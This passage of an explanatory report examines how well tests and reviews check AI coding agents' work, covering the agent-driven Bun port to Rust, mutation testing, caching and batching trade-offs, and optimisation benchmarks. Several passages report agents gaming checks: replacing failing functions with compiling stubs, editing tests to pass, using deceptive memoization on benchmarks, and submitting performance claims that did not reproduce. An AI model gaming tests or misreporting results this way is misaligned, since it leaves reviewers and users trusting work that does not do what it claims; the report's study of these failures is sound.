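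False rejection, where the tests fail a correct patch, usually costs less per case than accepting a faulty one. An engineer spends perhaps half an hour, or about $38, finding out that the build failed because the test is wrong. False rejection is also less common in everyday work than in a benchmark, because an agent can normally read the project's tests. An agent that could read the pylint tests, for example, would see the name get_annotation and use it.

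Being able to read the tests creates a different risk. If a correct change breaks a bad test and the agent has been told to make all the tests pass, it may alter the correct code to suit the test. It may also rewrite the test, which is the right fix in this case but dangerous when the test is correct. Developers can undermine tests too. After enough false alarms, they start to override failed tests without investigating, and the tests no longer stop real defects.

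False rejections can also lead a company to choose the wrong agent. *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes how the data company Snowflake tried to avoid this. The company built a benchmark from 65 of its own merged pull requests and kept a task only if the tests failed on the old code, passed with the engineers' fix, and survived 11 automatic checks and an adversarial review. The best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks in at least one of three attempts.

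The 95% figure relies on hidden tests to identify which of the three attempts succeeded. Ordinary work has no hidden tests, so a reviewer would have to decide which version to trust, and a manager can't count 95% of tasks as done. Snowflake's benchmark also doesn't measure whether a colleague would merge the result, which is what METR's study examined.

### Duplicate code that passes every test

A reviewer may reject a working change because the project already contains code that does the same job. In the shop example, another team has a function for expiry dates. An agent that doesn't find it may write a second one, and both will pass their tests. If the shop later changes its rule about time zones, a developer may update one function and overlook the other.

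Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, tried to measure how often this happens. Conventional tools look for copied text, so they can miss a function that does the same work in different words. The researchers used an AI model that turns each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that functions with similar purposes get similar lists. They compared every new function in a pull request with every function already in the project and recorded the closest match:

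redundancy score = highest similarity between any new function and any existing function

A score near 1 means at least one new function closely resembles an old one. The researchers excluded functions that a developer had only moved or renamed. They used the highest score instead of the average because a single duplicate of an important function can cause trouble.

Agents' pull requests had an average score of 0.287, compared with 0.153 for people's. Agents and people added about the same number of lines per file, and their code was similarly complex, so a team that monitored only these more familiar measures would have seen no problem.

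The result is plausible, and it fits METR's finding that maintainers reject some working patches over code quality. But it comes from 617 pull requests in a single Python project, crewAI, which people use to build AI agents. Because the method takes the highest of a pull request's scores, one that adds ten functions will usually score higher than one that adds two, even if its author is just as careful about reuse. Averages this low also suggest that many pull requests scored close to zero, perhaps because they added no functions. If agents add functions more often than people do, that alone could explain part of the difference. Functions can also look similar without being interchangeable. For example, a shop needs separate functions to check the expiry dates of discount codes and credit cards, even though their code will look much the same.

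Huang and colleagues then used a language model to sort human reviewers' comments by emotion, across a wider set of 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a person had written the code. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral and also showed more joy and sadness, while comments on people's changes showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that AI-written code looks good enough on the surface to make reviewers less watchful, so duplicates build up unnoticed.

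That goes further than the evidence. The study did not check whether reviewers were friendlier about changes that contained duplicates, and it measured duplication in one project but emotion across many. Few people get angry with a machine, and a reviewer can reject a change politely. The model that classified the comments was trained on general English, so it may have misread technical remarks. A better test would compare how often reviewers point out that a function already exists when an agent has duplicated it and when a person has.

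## Rewriting Bun: what a large test suite can and cannot check

When a change is too large for anyone to read before merging, the team depends mostly on its tests. In May 2026, AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026).

Anthropic has an interest in the rewrite going well. It bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner. Its product Claude Code runs on Bun, and the agents mostly used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses his employer and the model at the top of his post. Anyone can inspect the code and its history on GitHub, but readers have to take his word for the cost and for how much of the code he read.

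Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases memory when the program has finished with it. If they forget to release memory, the program uses more and more of it, and if they release it too early, the program may crash. Bun kept having such bugs even though its team ran the tests with a memory-error detector on every commit. The team also constantly ran a fuzzer, a program that generates unusual inputs in search of crashes. These tools find a memory error only when a run triggers it. Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before the program runs, except in blocks marked "unsafe".

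### How the agents did it

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and tried the resulting guide on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. Typically, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

Sumner mostly watched the workflows and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point he asked the agents to make the code compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with stubs, placeholders that compile but don't do the work. Finding a stub takes a reviewer or a test that needs the missing function. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

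When the whole test suite first ran in continuous integration, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on Linux, macOS and Windows and he had checked that none were being skipped.

### What the tests checked and what Sumner read

On Linux the suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they used Bun much as a customer's program would. This meant the same tests could check both the original and the rewrite. If the team had written tests for individual functions in Zig, the agents would have had to translate those too, and could have made the same mistake in a function and its test.

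Critics claimed that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. Sumner writes that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, which doesn't rule out edits. Some edits would have been legitimate. One test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old version ran out of the memory reserved for nesting. The Rust version needed less memory and could read the file, so the test failed. Changing the test is sensible in that case, but someone has to look at each such edit to tell it apart from cheating.

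Sumner read the translation guides, checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and compared "a lot of the code" with the Zig original, though he doesn't say how much. At the rough speed of 37 changed lines an hour derived from Google's logs, one person would need about 21,000 hours, or more than ten working years, to read all 780,000 or so lines of Rust once. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $1.6 million. A close translation is quicker to read than new code because the reader has the original beside it, but even at ten times the speed, one person would need about a working year.

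### What got past the tests

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion, a check a program runs on itself. Zig ran this code in every build. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, the ones users receive, so in those builds the file was never added and some web projects stopped updating properly during development. Debug builds, which developers use, keep these assertions, so a test run only on those builds could not have exposed the fault.

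Other regressions appeared only with unusual input or at large scale. Bun crashed on a certain kind of text file if it had an odd number of bytes, because the new code did not ignore the last byte as the old code had. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 where the Zig version used 2,048, which lowered the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Only a test with more than 270,000 names would have found this, and nobody would think to write one without a reason to suspect the limit.

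Users of Claude Code had been running the Rust version since 17 June. Sumner writes that it started 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found a version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code that was newer than any the team had released. This supports the claim that Anthropic was using the Rust version, but it isn't evidence of how well that version worked.

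*Bun 1.4* (Sumner and colleagues, 2026), the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) listed at least 12 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less had been timing out too early. The notes don't specify how many of the 12 regressions came from the port, and some may have come from the many features that 1.4 also added. New regressions are also common in ordinary releases. *Bun v1.4.2* (2026), published a day later, fixed two that 1.4.1 had introduced. Counting the regressions in Bun's earlier Zig releases would help show whether the port was unusually risky.

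Sumner also lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test, after building the same project 2,000 times in a row, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory and the new one used 609 MB. Some of these improvements came from work done after the translation, so the 128 and the 19 can't be compared directly as the port's gains and losses.

### What it cost and what outsiders found

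Before the merge, the agents used about $165,000 worth of tokens at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. At $75 an hour and 2,000 hours each, they would have cost $450,000. He says the team would never have done it that way.

The $165,000 excludes Sumner's time, the test machines and everything after the merge, including 11 rounds of AI security review and the fixes that followed. It also excludes the years of work spent on the test suite. A company without such a suite would have to pay for one before it could attempt a similar port.

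In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) tried to identify costs missing from the token bill. Bun's bot had 1,277 open pull requests on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Having a person review all 2,475, at the $50 each used in the cost formula, would cost about $124,000, three quarters of the token bill. That is probably too high an estimate for the port, because some of the pull requests are unrelated to the Rust code and maintainers can close many bot submissions without a full review. Lockwood also suggests a total approaching $800,000, but this depends on a hypothetical cost of $10,000 a day after the merge.

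The best outside evidence that the new version works comes from Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun. Its service pauses idle programs, and when one resumed, the old Bun still counted dead database connections as live, so new queries could wait forever. Prisma also had a script that reproduced a memory leak in the old version. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer saying the Rust version handled the same failures "perfectly". But Prisma was testing for problems it already knew about, and its post also promotes its service.

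Some critics have interests too. Kelley created Zig, which lost one of its best-known projects when Bun switched to Rust. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) writes that Sumner's early habit of rushing into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve led to mediocre engineering. If so, some of the old bugs may have had more to do with how the team wrote Bun than with Zig.

### Why a port is easier to check than a new feature

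In a port, the old program can serve as the test oracle, because its output shows what the new version should do with the same input. A team can generate millions of files, run both versions on each and investigate every difference, without working out the right answers beforehand. Such a comparison would have exposed the crash described above if it had included files with an odd number of bytes.

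The old program is a reliable standard for testing the port only where its owners want to keep the old behaviour. The port also copied some of Bun's old mistakes, including one that could make the program write just past the end of a list. The lower limit on file names made it possible to trigger that mistake, and Rust stopped the program before it could write there. If both versions had done the same wrong thing, comparing them would have shown no difference.

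Behavioural tests also can't show whether a port has achieved its purpose. *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) tests agents on moving whole projects to a new language or technology. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5 translated cmark, a text-formatting program, from C into Rust. The translation passed all 4,184 checks but scored zero because it reproduced the C code's hand-managed memory in unsafe Rust. Across different models and settings, five of 26 attempts at this task passed every test, but all five failed a separate audit of whether the migration was genuine.

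Sumner chose a close translation so that his team would recognise its own code, and planned to make it more like ordinary Rust later. About 4% of the new code is in unsafe blocks, many of them single lines that deal with C or C++ libraries. Bun therefore gets much more of Rust's protection than that version of cmark did, but its test suite would have passed with or without that protection.

Agents have ported other programs too. *Static analysis-guided agentic AI translation enables Rust as a full stack bioinformatics* (2026) reports that agents could translate most of the biology software tried. Most of the Rust versions were at least as fast as the originals, but several used more memory. Translations from C still looked like C and needed another pass to turn them into ordinary Rust.

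A new feature usually has no old program to compare with. When the shop in the earlier example asks for discount codes, no earlier version of the checkout can show whether a code should work until midnight in California. Bun is unusual because many of its new features imitate Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript. Bun 1.4 added 1,517 tests from Node's own suite, so its developers could use expected answers that other people had already written.

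### Every line tested, and still wrong

A large suite can execute a line of code many times without checking the behaviour that matters. Suppose the shop promises 10% off orders from $100, and an agent writes this rule:

*If the order is more than $100, charge 90% of it. Otherwise, charge the full amount.*

The rule should begin "if the order is at least $100". The agent writes one test with a $50 order, which should cost $50, and another with a $150 order, which should cost $135. Both pass, and coverage is 100% because the first runs the "otherwise" part and the second runs the discount. But a customer with an order of exactly $100 pays $100 instead of $90. That may happen fairly often, because people add things to their basket to reach a discount.

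Mutation testing can expose this gap. A tool makes a small change to the code, runs the tests and records whether any fail. It then undoes the change and tries another. The table shows four such changes to the shop's rule.

| Planted change | Price of a $50 order | Price of a $150 order | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $135 | |
| "More than" becomes "less than" | $45 | $150 | Yes |
| 10% off becomes 20% off | $50 | $120 | Yes |
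| $100 becomes $101 | $50 | $135 | No |
| "More than" becomes "at least" | $50 | $135 | No |

The mutation score is the share of planted changes that the tests catch, here two out of four, or 50%. The last change is the correct rule. The tool can't detect that, but the result shows that the tests pass with either rule. A developer who sees this will probably ask what should happen at exactly $100, look up the shop's promise and add a test that expects $90. That test fails, and the developer corrects the rule.

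If the tool now changes the corrected threshold from $100 to $99, all three tests pass, because none of them uses an order between those amounts. A fourth test that checks that a $99.99 order costs the full price would catch the change.

The 19 regressions in Bun were a bit like planted faults that the tests failed to catch, though the analogy isn't exact because some appeared only in release builds or very large projects. We can't tell from Sumner's figure of more than a million comparisons how many such faults remain, because many of the comparisons may check similar behaviour. In the same way, a thousand tests with orders between $150 and $200 would not find the shop's mistake.

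Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for each planted change. Lockwood estimates that Bun's automatic checks take about 40 minutes per pull request. Running them for 1,000 planted changes, one after another, would take about 28 days. A team can shorten this time by planting changes only in code it has just edited and running only the tests that execute that code.

Some planted changes also don't affect what the program does. If every order is a whole number of dollars, "at least $100" and "more than $99" mean the same thing, so no test can distinguish them. Somebody has to decide which of the changes the tests don't catch matter, so catching 100% is a poor target.

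### Old code that has no tests

Many companies don't have a test suite like Bun's. Before agents can safely change old code that has no tests, the team needs to find out what the code does now. Suppose a company has a ten-year-old function that calculates prices. A developer can run it on 10,000 past orders and save the results. If an agent then rewrites the function, the team can run the new version on the same orders and look at any price that changes.

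An agent can do most of this recording. It has to hold the date and exchange rates fixed, or prices will change for reasons unrelated to the code. It should also remove customers' names and addresses. Past orders won't cover every case, so the agent should invent some unusual orders too. For example, if nobody has ever combined a gift card with a discount code, the recording can't show what happens when someone does.

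The team then has to decide which of the recorded behaviour it wants to keep. Perhaps orders of exactly $100 have never received the discount, although the website advertises it. That is a mistake, and a test should not preserve it. Staff orders may never receive the discount either, which also looks like a mistake, but someone in accounts may know that staff already get a different one. An agent can list these oddities, but it usually can't tell from the code which ones the company relies on.

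If there are 40 of these decisions and each takes someone half an hour at $75 an hour, they cost $1,500. That is more than the agent is likely to charge for recording the behaviour and writing the tests. The cost is easy to underestimate because the person who knows the answer may be busy or may have left the company.

The agent should write permanent tests only after these decisions. The expected price for a $100 order is then $90, even though the old function returned $100. If the team skips the decisions and turns the whole recording into tests, every old bug becomes a requirement. An agent that later fixes one will see a test fail and may put the bug back. Without the recording, a rewrite may remove the exception for staff unnoticed. The unclear cases can stay in the suite as temporary tests, marked as recorded but not approved.

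Missing tests may partly explain why developers at the company with the doubling target gained less from AI in older repositories. He and colleagues did not measure test quality there, so this is a guess.

### When the agent writes the tests too

Agents can write tests quickly and will probably write many of the tests that old code needs. But in Wynter's experiment, they often failed to fix violations of project rules, including the rule that new commands need tests. In *Merged, Not Measured*, many of the tests submitted with speed improvements also passed on the old code. That would be a warning sign for a bug fix, where at least one new test should fail before the fix and pass after it.

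Asking the agent for more tests, or for a higher mutation score, doesn't correct a misunderstanding. Suppose the agent reads "from $100" as "more than $100". It writes the wrong rule, then adds tests that check that a $100 order costs $100 and a $100.01 order costs $90.01. Together with the original two tests, these catch all four changes in the table. Coverage and the mutation score are both 100%, but customers with $100 orders still pay too much.

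The agent may reach the same result without misreading anything at first. If someone asks it to write tests for existing code, it can work out the expected answers by reading the code, or by running it and copying the output. This is useful for recording old behaviour, but when the code is new, the tests confirm whatever it happens to do.

A second agent that sees the request but not the code would avoid copying the first one's mistakes in this way. Sumner similarly kept the reviewing agents separate from those that wrote the code. But both agents may misread an ambiguous request in the same way, especially if they use the same model.

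Some checks avoid the problem because they require very little knowledge of what the code should do. After the port, Bun's team set up new fuzzers that ran its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, 100 billion times on generated inputs, which led to about 15 pull requests. A fuzzer can look for crashes without a correct output to compare against, because a parser should not crash on any file. It would not find the shop's mistake, because the program doesn't crash when it charges $100 for a $100 order.

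For the discount, it would help most if the product manager gave the agent a few example orders with the right prices before it started: the customer pays $99.99 for a $99.99 order, $90 for a $100 order, and $135 for a $150 order. She can do this in a few minutes without reading code. The team should also stop the agent from editing those prices, or at least have someone review any edit.

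## Caching and batching: design choices whose cost depends on real traffic

A product manager can write down in advance what a $100 order should cost, and a test can check that the shop calculates that price. A change meant to make the shop faster or cheaper to run may have no expected result to test against, because the gain depends on what customers will do. A reviewer can read every line of the change, find it correct and still not know whether it helps.

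Caching and batching are two common changes of this kind. A cache stores the result of slow work so the program can reuse it, and batching collects small jobs and does them together. Among the 1,262 performance fixes by agents in *Merged, Not Measured*, caching was the main remedy in 20% and batching in 6%. When a program repeated the same computation, agents chose a cache 67% of the time.

### How much a cache saves

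Suppose the shop's product pages are slow because every request makes the database assemble the price, the stock level and the reviews. An agent adds a cache. The first request for a product stores the assembled data in the server's memory, and requests over the next 60 seconds reuse it. A request that finds a stored copy is a hit, any other request is a miss, and the hit rate h is the share of hits. Two formulas describe the effect:

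mean latency = h × t(hit) + (1 − h) × t(miss)

backend load = (1 − h) × requests

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a second, and each takes 2 milliseconds (ms) if the cache can answer it (a hit) or 100 ms if it has to go to the database (a miss). With a hit rate of 95%, the mean latency, or average time a request takes, is 6.9 ms, and the database handles 500 requests a second. With a hit rate of 80%, the mean latency is 21.6 ms and the database handles 2,000 requests a second. The database has four times as much work because only misses reach it, and they have gone from 5% of requests to 20%.

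The reviewer can find the 60 seconds in the code, but not the hit rate. That depends on how often customers ask for the same thing within 60 seconds. If requests arrive at random and a stored copy gets n of them on average before it expires, each miss leads to n hits, so

h = n/(n + 1)

If 30,000 products share the 10,000 requests a second equally, each product gets 20 requests a minute, and the cache hit rate is 20/21, or about 95%. The agent's code stores a separate copy of each product for each currency. The table shows how the same code performs under other invented conditions.

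| Conditions | n | Hit rate | Database requests a second | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 products, one currency, one server | 20 | 95.2% | 476 | 6.7 ms |
| Customers use five currencies equally | 4 | 80% | 2,000 | 21.6 ms |
| One currency, ten servers with separate caches | 2 | 66.7% | 3,333 | 34.7 ms |
| One currency, one server, only 10 requests a second | 0.02 | 2% | 9.8 | 98.1 ms |

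The small shop in the last row gets almost nothing from the cache, and it probably doesn't need one, since most databases can easily answer ten requests a second. Real hit rates would be higher than these because some products are more popular than others, and an equal split of requests is the worst case for this kind of cache. How much higher also depends on the customers, so it can't be determined from the code.

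The mean can also understate how long customers wait. If the hit rate is 95% and a page needs 20 lookups and waits for the slowest, all 20 are hits for only 36% of pages. The other 64% still take 100 ms.

### Tests that ask for the same thing twice

The obvious test for a cache requests the same product twice and checks that the database received only one query. *Merged, Not Measured* describes a pull request in which Copilot submitted a similar test to GitButler, a version control program. GitButler looked up the user's name and email address separately for every branch on the screen, so Copilot added a cache that kept them for 30 seconds. The test called the function that returns the name twice and checked that only one call reached the settings.

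That test shows that the cache works, but it never displays a list of branches, so it can't measure how many lookups the cache would save on a real screen. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because GitButler's query system already had a cache.

A speed test can mislead in the same way. If the shop's agent requests ten products 100 times each within a minute, only ten of the 1,000 requests are misses, so the hit rate is 99% and the mean latency is about 3 ms. If real customers make 1,000 requests for 600 different products, the hit rate is 40% and the mean latency is about 61 ms, even though the agent measured its own test traffic accurately.

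Reviewers can spot some useless caches by reading the code. In wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio, Codex tried to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The code reused the data only if the current audio matched a saved reference, but it never saved one, so it recomputed the data for decoded audio every time. The project's owner, who had opened the pull request through Codex, merged it after four minutes. A test that counted the computations would have exposed the fault.

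### Old data and memory

Keeping copies for longer raises the hit rate but shows customers older data. With five currencies, the shop could keep copies for five minutes instead of one, which would bring n back to 20 and the hit rate back to 95%. But if every price changes when a sale starts at noon, about 1.4 million requests would return an old price before the copies expire, compared with about 240,000 if copies last one minute. A five-minute delay matters little for product reviews, but the shop may lose an order if the checkout page shows a different price from the product page.

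Alternatively, the program can delete a stored copy as soon as the data changes, which programmers call invalidation. The reviewer then has to find every piece of code that can change a price, including, say, a spreadsheet import that another team runs at night. Timing can still defeat a complete set of deletions:

1. A customer's request reads the old price from the database.
2. An employee changes the price, and the program deletes the stored copy.
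3. The customer's request finishes and stores the old price it read in step 1.

The old price now stays in the cache until the entry expires. A test that performs one action at a time never produces this sequence. How often it happens in the shop depends on how much traffic the product page gets when its price changes.

How long data can acceptably be cached depends on the users. In a pull request to the scheduling service Cal.com, Devin proposed caching the results of two lookups on the availability page for up to an hour. Unless other code cleared the cache, someone who changed her working hours could have seen the old hours for up to an hour. No human commented, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after nearly nine days.

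The cache also uses memory. Copies of 30,000 products in five currencies, at 20 kilobytes each, take up to 3 gigabytes on every server. A server with less room than that has to discard copies early, which lowers the hit rate further.

### Batching and the wait to fill a batch

Suppose the shop tells its warehouse about each order. Opening a connection takes 20 ms however many orders the shop sends, and each order takes another 1 ms. If F is the fixed cost, c the cost of each item and B the number of items in a batch, then

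cost per item = F/B + c

Sending orders one at a time costs 21 ms each, while batches of 50 cost 20/50 + 1 = 1.4 ms each. This saving is easy to verify from the code and a short measurement. The delay depends on how fast orders arrive. The first order in a batch of 50 waits for 49 others, and the last doesn't wait at all, so on average an order waits half the time that 49 arrivals take. With λ arrivals a second,

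mean wait to fill a batch = (B − 1)/(2λ)

At 100 orders a second the mean wait is 49/200 = 0.245 seconds. At 5 orders a second it is 4.9 seconds. The last few orders of the evening might wait until morning. Programmers usually add a time limit, so that the program sends the batch when it is full or when the limit expires, even if it is only partly full. The table compares the designs. "Busy" is the share of one worker's time that the job takes.

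| Design | 100 orders a second | 5 orders a second |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 21 ms of work each, 210% busy | 21 ms of work each, 10.5% busy |
| Batches of 50 | 1.4 ms, 14% busy, mean wait 0.245 s | 1.4 ms, 0.7% busy, mean wait 4.9 s |
| Batches of 50 or a limit of 0.1 s | 2.8 ms, 28% busy, mean wait 0.055 s | 14.3 ms, 7% busy, mean wait 0.083 s |

At 100 orders a second, batching lets one worker do a job that would otherwise take three. At 5 orders a second, one worker is idle about 90% of the time even without batching, so batches of 50 save the shop almost no money, and orders wait longer than they would at 100 a second. The warehouse probably won't notice a five-second delay, but customers would if the shop used the same code for a fraud check during checkout.

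Batching also means that one failure can affect more orders. If the program crashes, it can lose up to 49 waiting orders unless it has saved them elsewhere. One malformed order may cause the warehouse to reject the other 49 as well.

A test that submits 50 orders at once fills the batch immediately, so it measures the saving without the wait. A similar problem occurred in VibeTunnel, which shows a computer's command line in a web browser. An agent made the program wait for a pause in the output before sending an update. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran the change and found that it cut updates by 75% on the agent's example, where output came in bursts. When output arrived steadily, there was no pause, so the program sent nothing and the display froze for four seconds. One of the project's existing tests failed on the new version, and the project did not merge it.

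### When a system stays overloaded

Both latency examples assume that the database can handle every request it receives. Suppose the service gets 10,000 requests a second and the database can answer 1,000. At a cache hit rate of 95%, only 500 requests a second reach the database, so its capacity looks ample. But if an engineer restarts the server, the cache empties and all 10,000 go to the database.

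If the shop stored each answer as it came, the cache would refill within a minute or two. But suppose database requests time out after one second and the shop's server discards answers that arrive later. After the first second, about 9,000 requests are waiting, which is nine seconds' work. The database reaches each new request long after it has timed out. Almost no answers get into the cache, so the database receives another 10,000 requests in the next second, plus those from customers who reload the page. The shop stays down even though the restart is over and the number of customers is normal.

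In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) called this a metastable failure, meaning that a system stays overloaded after the event that triggered the overload has passed. Drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, they described outages that lasted from minutes to hours and could happen without broken hardware, a wrong setting or a software bug. The root cause was often a feature that made the system more efficient or more reliable. In the shop, the cache is the feature that improves efficiency. Automatic retries, which resend failed requests, are meant to improve reliability, but here they would add to the queue.

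*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 such failures from public incident reports, at organisations ranging from the largest cloud operators to small companies. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so the 22 can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it isn't limited to large companies. In a blog post, the engineer Marc Brooker (2021) considers the 2021 paper important but thinks it overstates its novelty, because control engineering, health care and operations research have long dealt with similar behaviour.

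To recover, the shop has to turn customers away. If it admits 900 requests a second, the database can answer them in time, the cache starts to refill, and the shop can gradually admit more. It could prevent the failure by limiting how many requests may wait for the database and immediately refusing the rest. A reviewer can check that such a limit exists, but the right limit depends on the database's real capacity.

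This problem is hard to catch in review because each change may be reasonable on its own. When the agent added the cache, the database could presumably handle all the shop's traffic, so losing the cache would only have made pages slow. The shop came to depend on the cache later, perhaps when someone noticed that the database was mostly idle and moved it to a smaller machine to save money. The shop then needed a hit rate of at least 90% to stay up. Introducing five currencies would lower the hit rate to 80% and overload the database, even without a restart.

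### How well agents make software faster

Several benchmarks test whether agents can speed up existing software. *GSO* (2025) uses real codebases from just before a developer made them faster. Each task has tests of correctness and running time. An attempt succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speed-up. If the developer made the code ten times as fast, the agent has to make it at least 9.5 times as fast.

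When *GSO* was released, the best model succeeded on less than 5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 later became the first to reach 25%, according to the benchmark's own update (2025). By July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 44.1% of the 102 tasks and GPT-5.5 40.2%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering*. These results predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best current score may well be higher.

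Some of the successes may not be real. GSO reports that top models use deceptive optimisations, including memoization, where a function stores its result for each input. If a test repeatedly times a function on the same input, a memoized version computes the answer once and then looks nearly instant. It might be no faster on real inputs that seldom repeat. The shop's repeated test requests caused the same problem. GSO now publishes a second score that penalises such tricks, but Stanford's description of its scores doesn't mention the adjustment.

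*SWE-fficiency* (2025) uses 498 tasks from data science, machine learning and high-performance computing, and separates the workload that measures speed from the tests that check correctness. It scores an agent's speed-up as a fraction of the expert's. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, agents initially scored below 0.23. LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists a score of 0.348 for MiniMax M3, which would mean a speed-up of about 3.5 times where the expert achieved ten. That is the only score listed and it is self-reported, so it is weak evidence of how much agents have improved. A smaller benchmark, *SWE-Perf* (2025), consists of 140 performance pull requests from nine Python projects.

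Even if an agent scores well on these benchmarks, the shop's reviewer still can't tell whether its cache will suit the shop's customers. Each benchmark task comes with a workload, and the agent has to make the code faster for that workload. Nobody has supplied one for the shop, and a cache that works very well for one set of customers can be useless for another.

### What agents measure in their pull requests

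Agents could supply some of this missing information with their changes. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,130 performance pull requests by agents and 1,130 by people, collected up to June 2026 from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. About 82% of the agents' pull requests and 81% of the people's included some evidence that the change worked. This evidence was often an argument from the code, such as that the new version takes fewer steps. Among pull requests whose type of evidence was clear, 46% of the agents' relied mainly on a benchmark, compared with 57% of the people's.

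Agents had caught up on this measure by the second quarter of 2026, with 60% against 59% for people. But Peng and colleagues did not run any of the code, and they warn that agents may have learned to imitate benchmark reports without measuring any better.

Only about half of the pull requests with evidence gave a number for performance, and most of those gave just one. Running time was the most common measure. No more than about 5% reported anything about data traffic, which includes cache hit rates and counts of database queries. These figures cover all kinds of optimisation, so the share reporting data traffic may be higher among caching changes.

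Peng and colleagues also looked at 130 pull requests that added caching or buffering (holding data in memory on its way somewhere else) and included a benchmark or a profile, which records where a program spends its time. Of these, 96 reported an improvement in speed or data traffic. Only 29 of the 96 also gave a figure for memory, and in 17 of those memory use got worse. Agents and people were about equally likely to leave out the memory figure. A reviewer who sees only the improvement can't tell how much memory the cache uses.

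The improvements that agents report can't always be reproduced either. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran 23 rejected agent-written fixes that had included a measurement. Six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement, or a clear gain where the agent had claimed no number. Four achieved less, and 13 brought no improvement or none that could be demonstrated. One of the 13, a cache for the 3D program Blender, made a test 57 times slower. The agent's own before-and-after comparison had measured the same version twice. An AI agent constructed the workload for 16 of the 23 re-runs, so some of these fixes might have done better on their projects' real traffic.

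The size of the workload mattered in the merged fixes as well. The study re-ran 30 of them at three sizes, and eight were slower than the old code at one or more sizes. One change to a Java library replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which repeatedly halves the list. The new code was 9% slower with the four entries in the agent's own test and 4.8 times faster with 600. Whether the change speeds up the library for its users depends on how many entries they store.

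Someone who knows how people use the software can sometimes judge a design choice without a measurement. In a monitoring tool called Thoth, Copilot delayed loading some libraries until the INIT command needed them, and reported that start-up time fell from about 170 ms to 13 ms. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would load them anyway. Such questions are rare, though, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the rejections.

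### Finding out before release

The shop probably already has most of the missing facts in its servers' request log. A short script can go through yesterday's log, track what the proposed cache would have held at each moment, and count the hits. It can also try different storage times and numbers of servers. An agent can write the script in minutes, and running it costs almost nothing. For batching, the arrival times in the log show how long each order would have waited.

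Counting the hits a cache would have had on yesterday's log should usually be the first check, because it replaces the most important guess, how often the cache will be hit. It works only if the log records whatever distinguishes one stored copy from another, such as the currency. Yesterday's log also can't include currencies the shop will introduce next month or the first minute of a future sale. The hit count doesn't show how fast the new code runs or how much load the database can take.

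A load test can measure both by sending artificial requests to a copy of the shop at an increasing rate until the copy slows down or fails. The copy needs a full-size database to reveal a database limit such as 1,000 requests a second. If setting this up takes an engineer two days at $75 an hour, the labor costs $1,200, as much as 24 reviews at $50 each, and the machines cost extra. That makes sense if the test has a 2% chance of preventing a $60,000 outage, but not for every small change. Later tests cost less if the team keeps the copy up to date.

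The person who writes a load test chooses what the simulated customers request. If those customers request only ten products, the cache hit rate will be 99% at any load. Many load tests also hide overload, because each simulated customer waits for an answer before sending the next request. A hundred such customers send 1,000 requests a second when answers take 100 ms, but only 100 when answers take a second, so the load falls as the system slows down, whereas real customers would keep arriving. To reveal a metastable failure, a test has to keep sending requests at the same rate, empty the cache partway through and check whether the shop recovers.

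Replaying recorded traffic means the team doesn't have to guess what customers want. The team sends yesterday's requests to the new version in their original order and with their original timing. It first has to replace the payment and email services with substitutes, so that the replay doesn't charge customers again. It also has to remove personal data from the recording and restore the database to its state at the start of the day. This preparation can easily cost more than the machines. A replay still can't show how customers would have reacted to the new version. They may open more pages if the site is faster, and they reload pages that fail.

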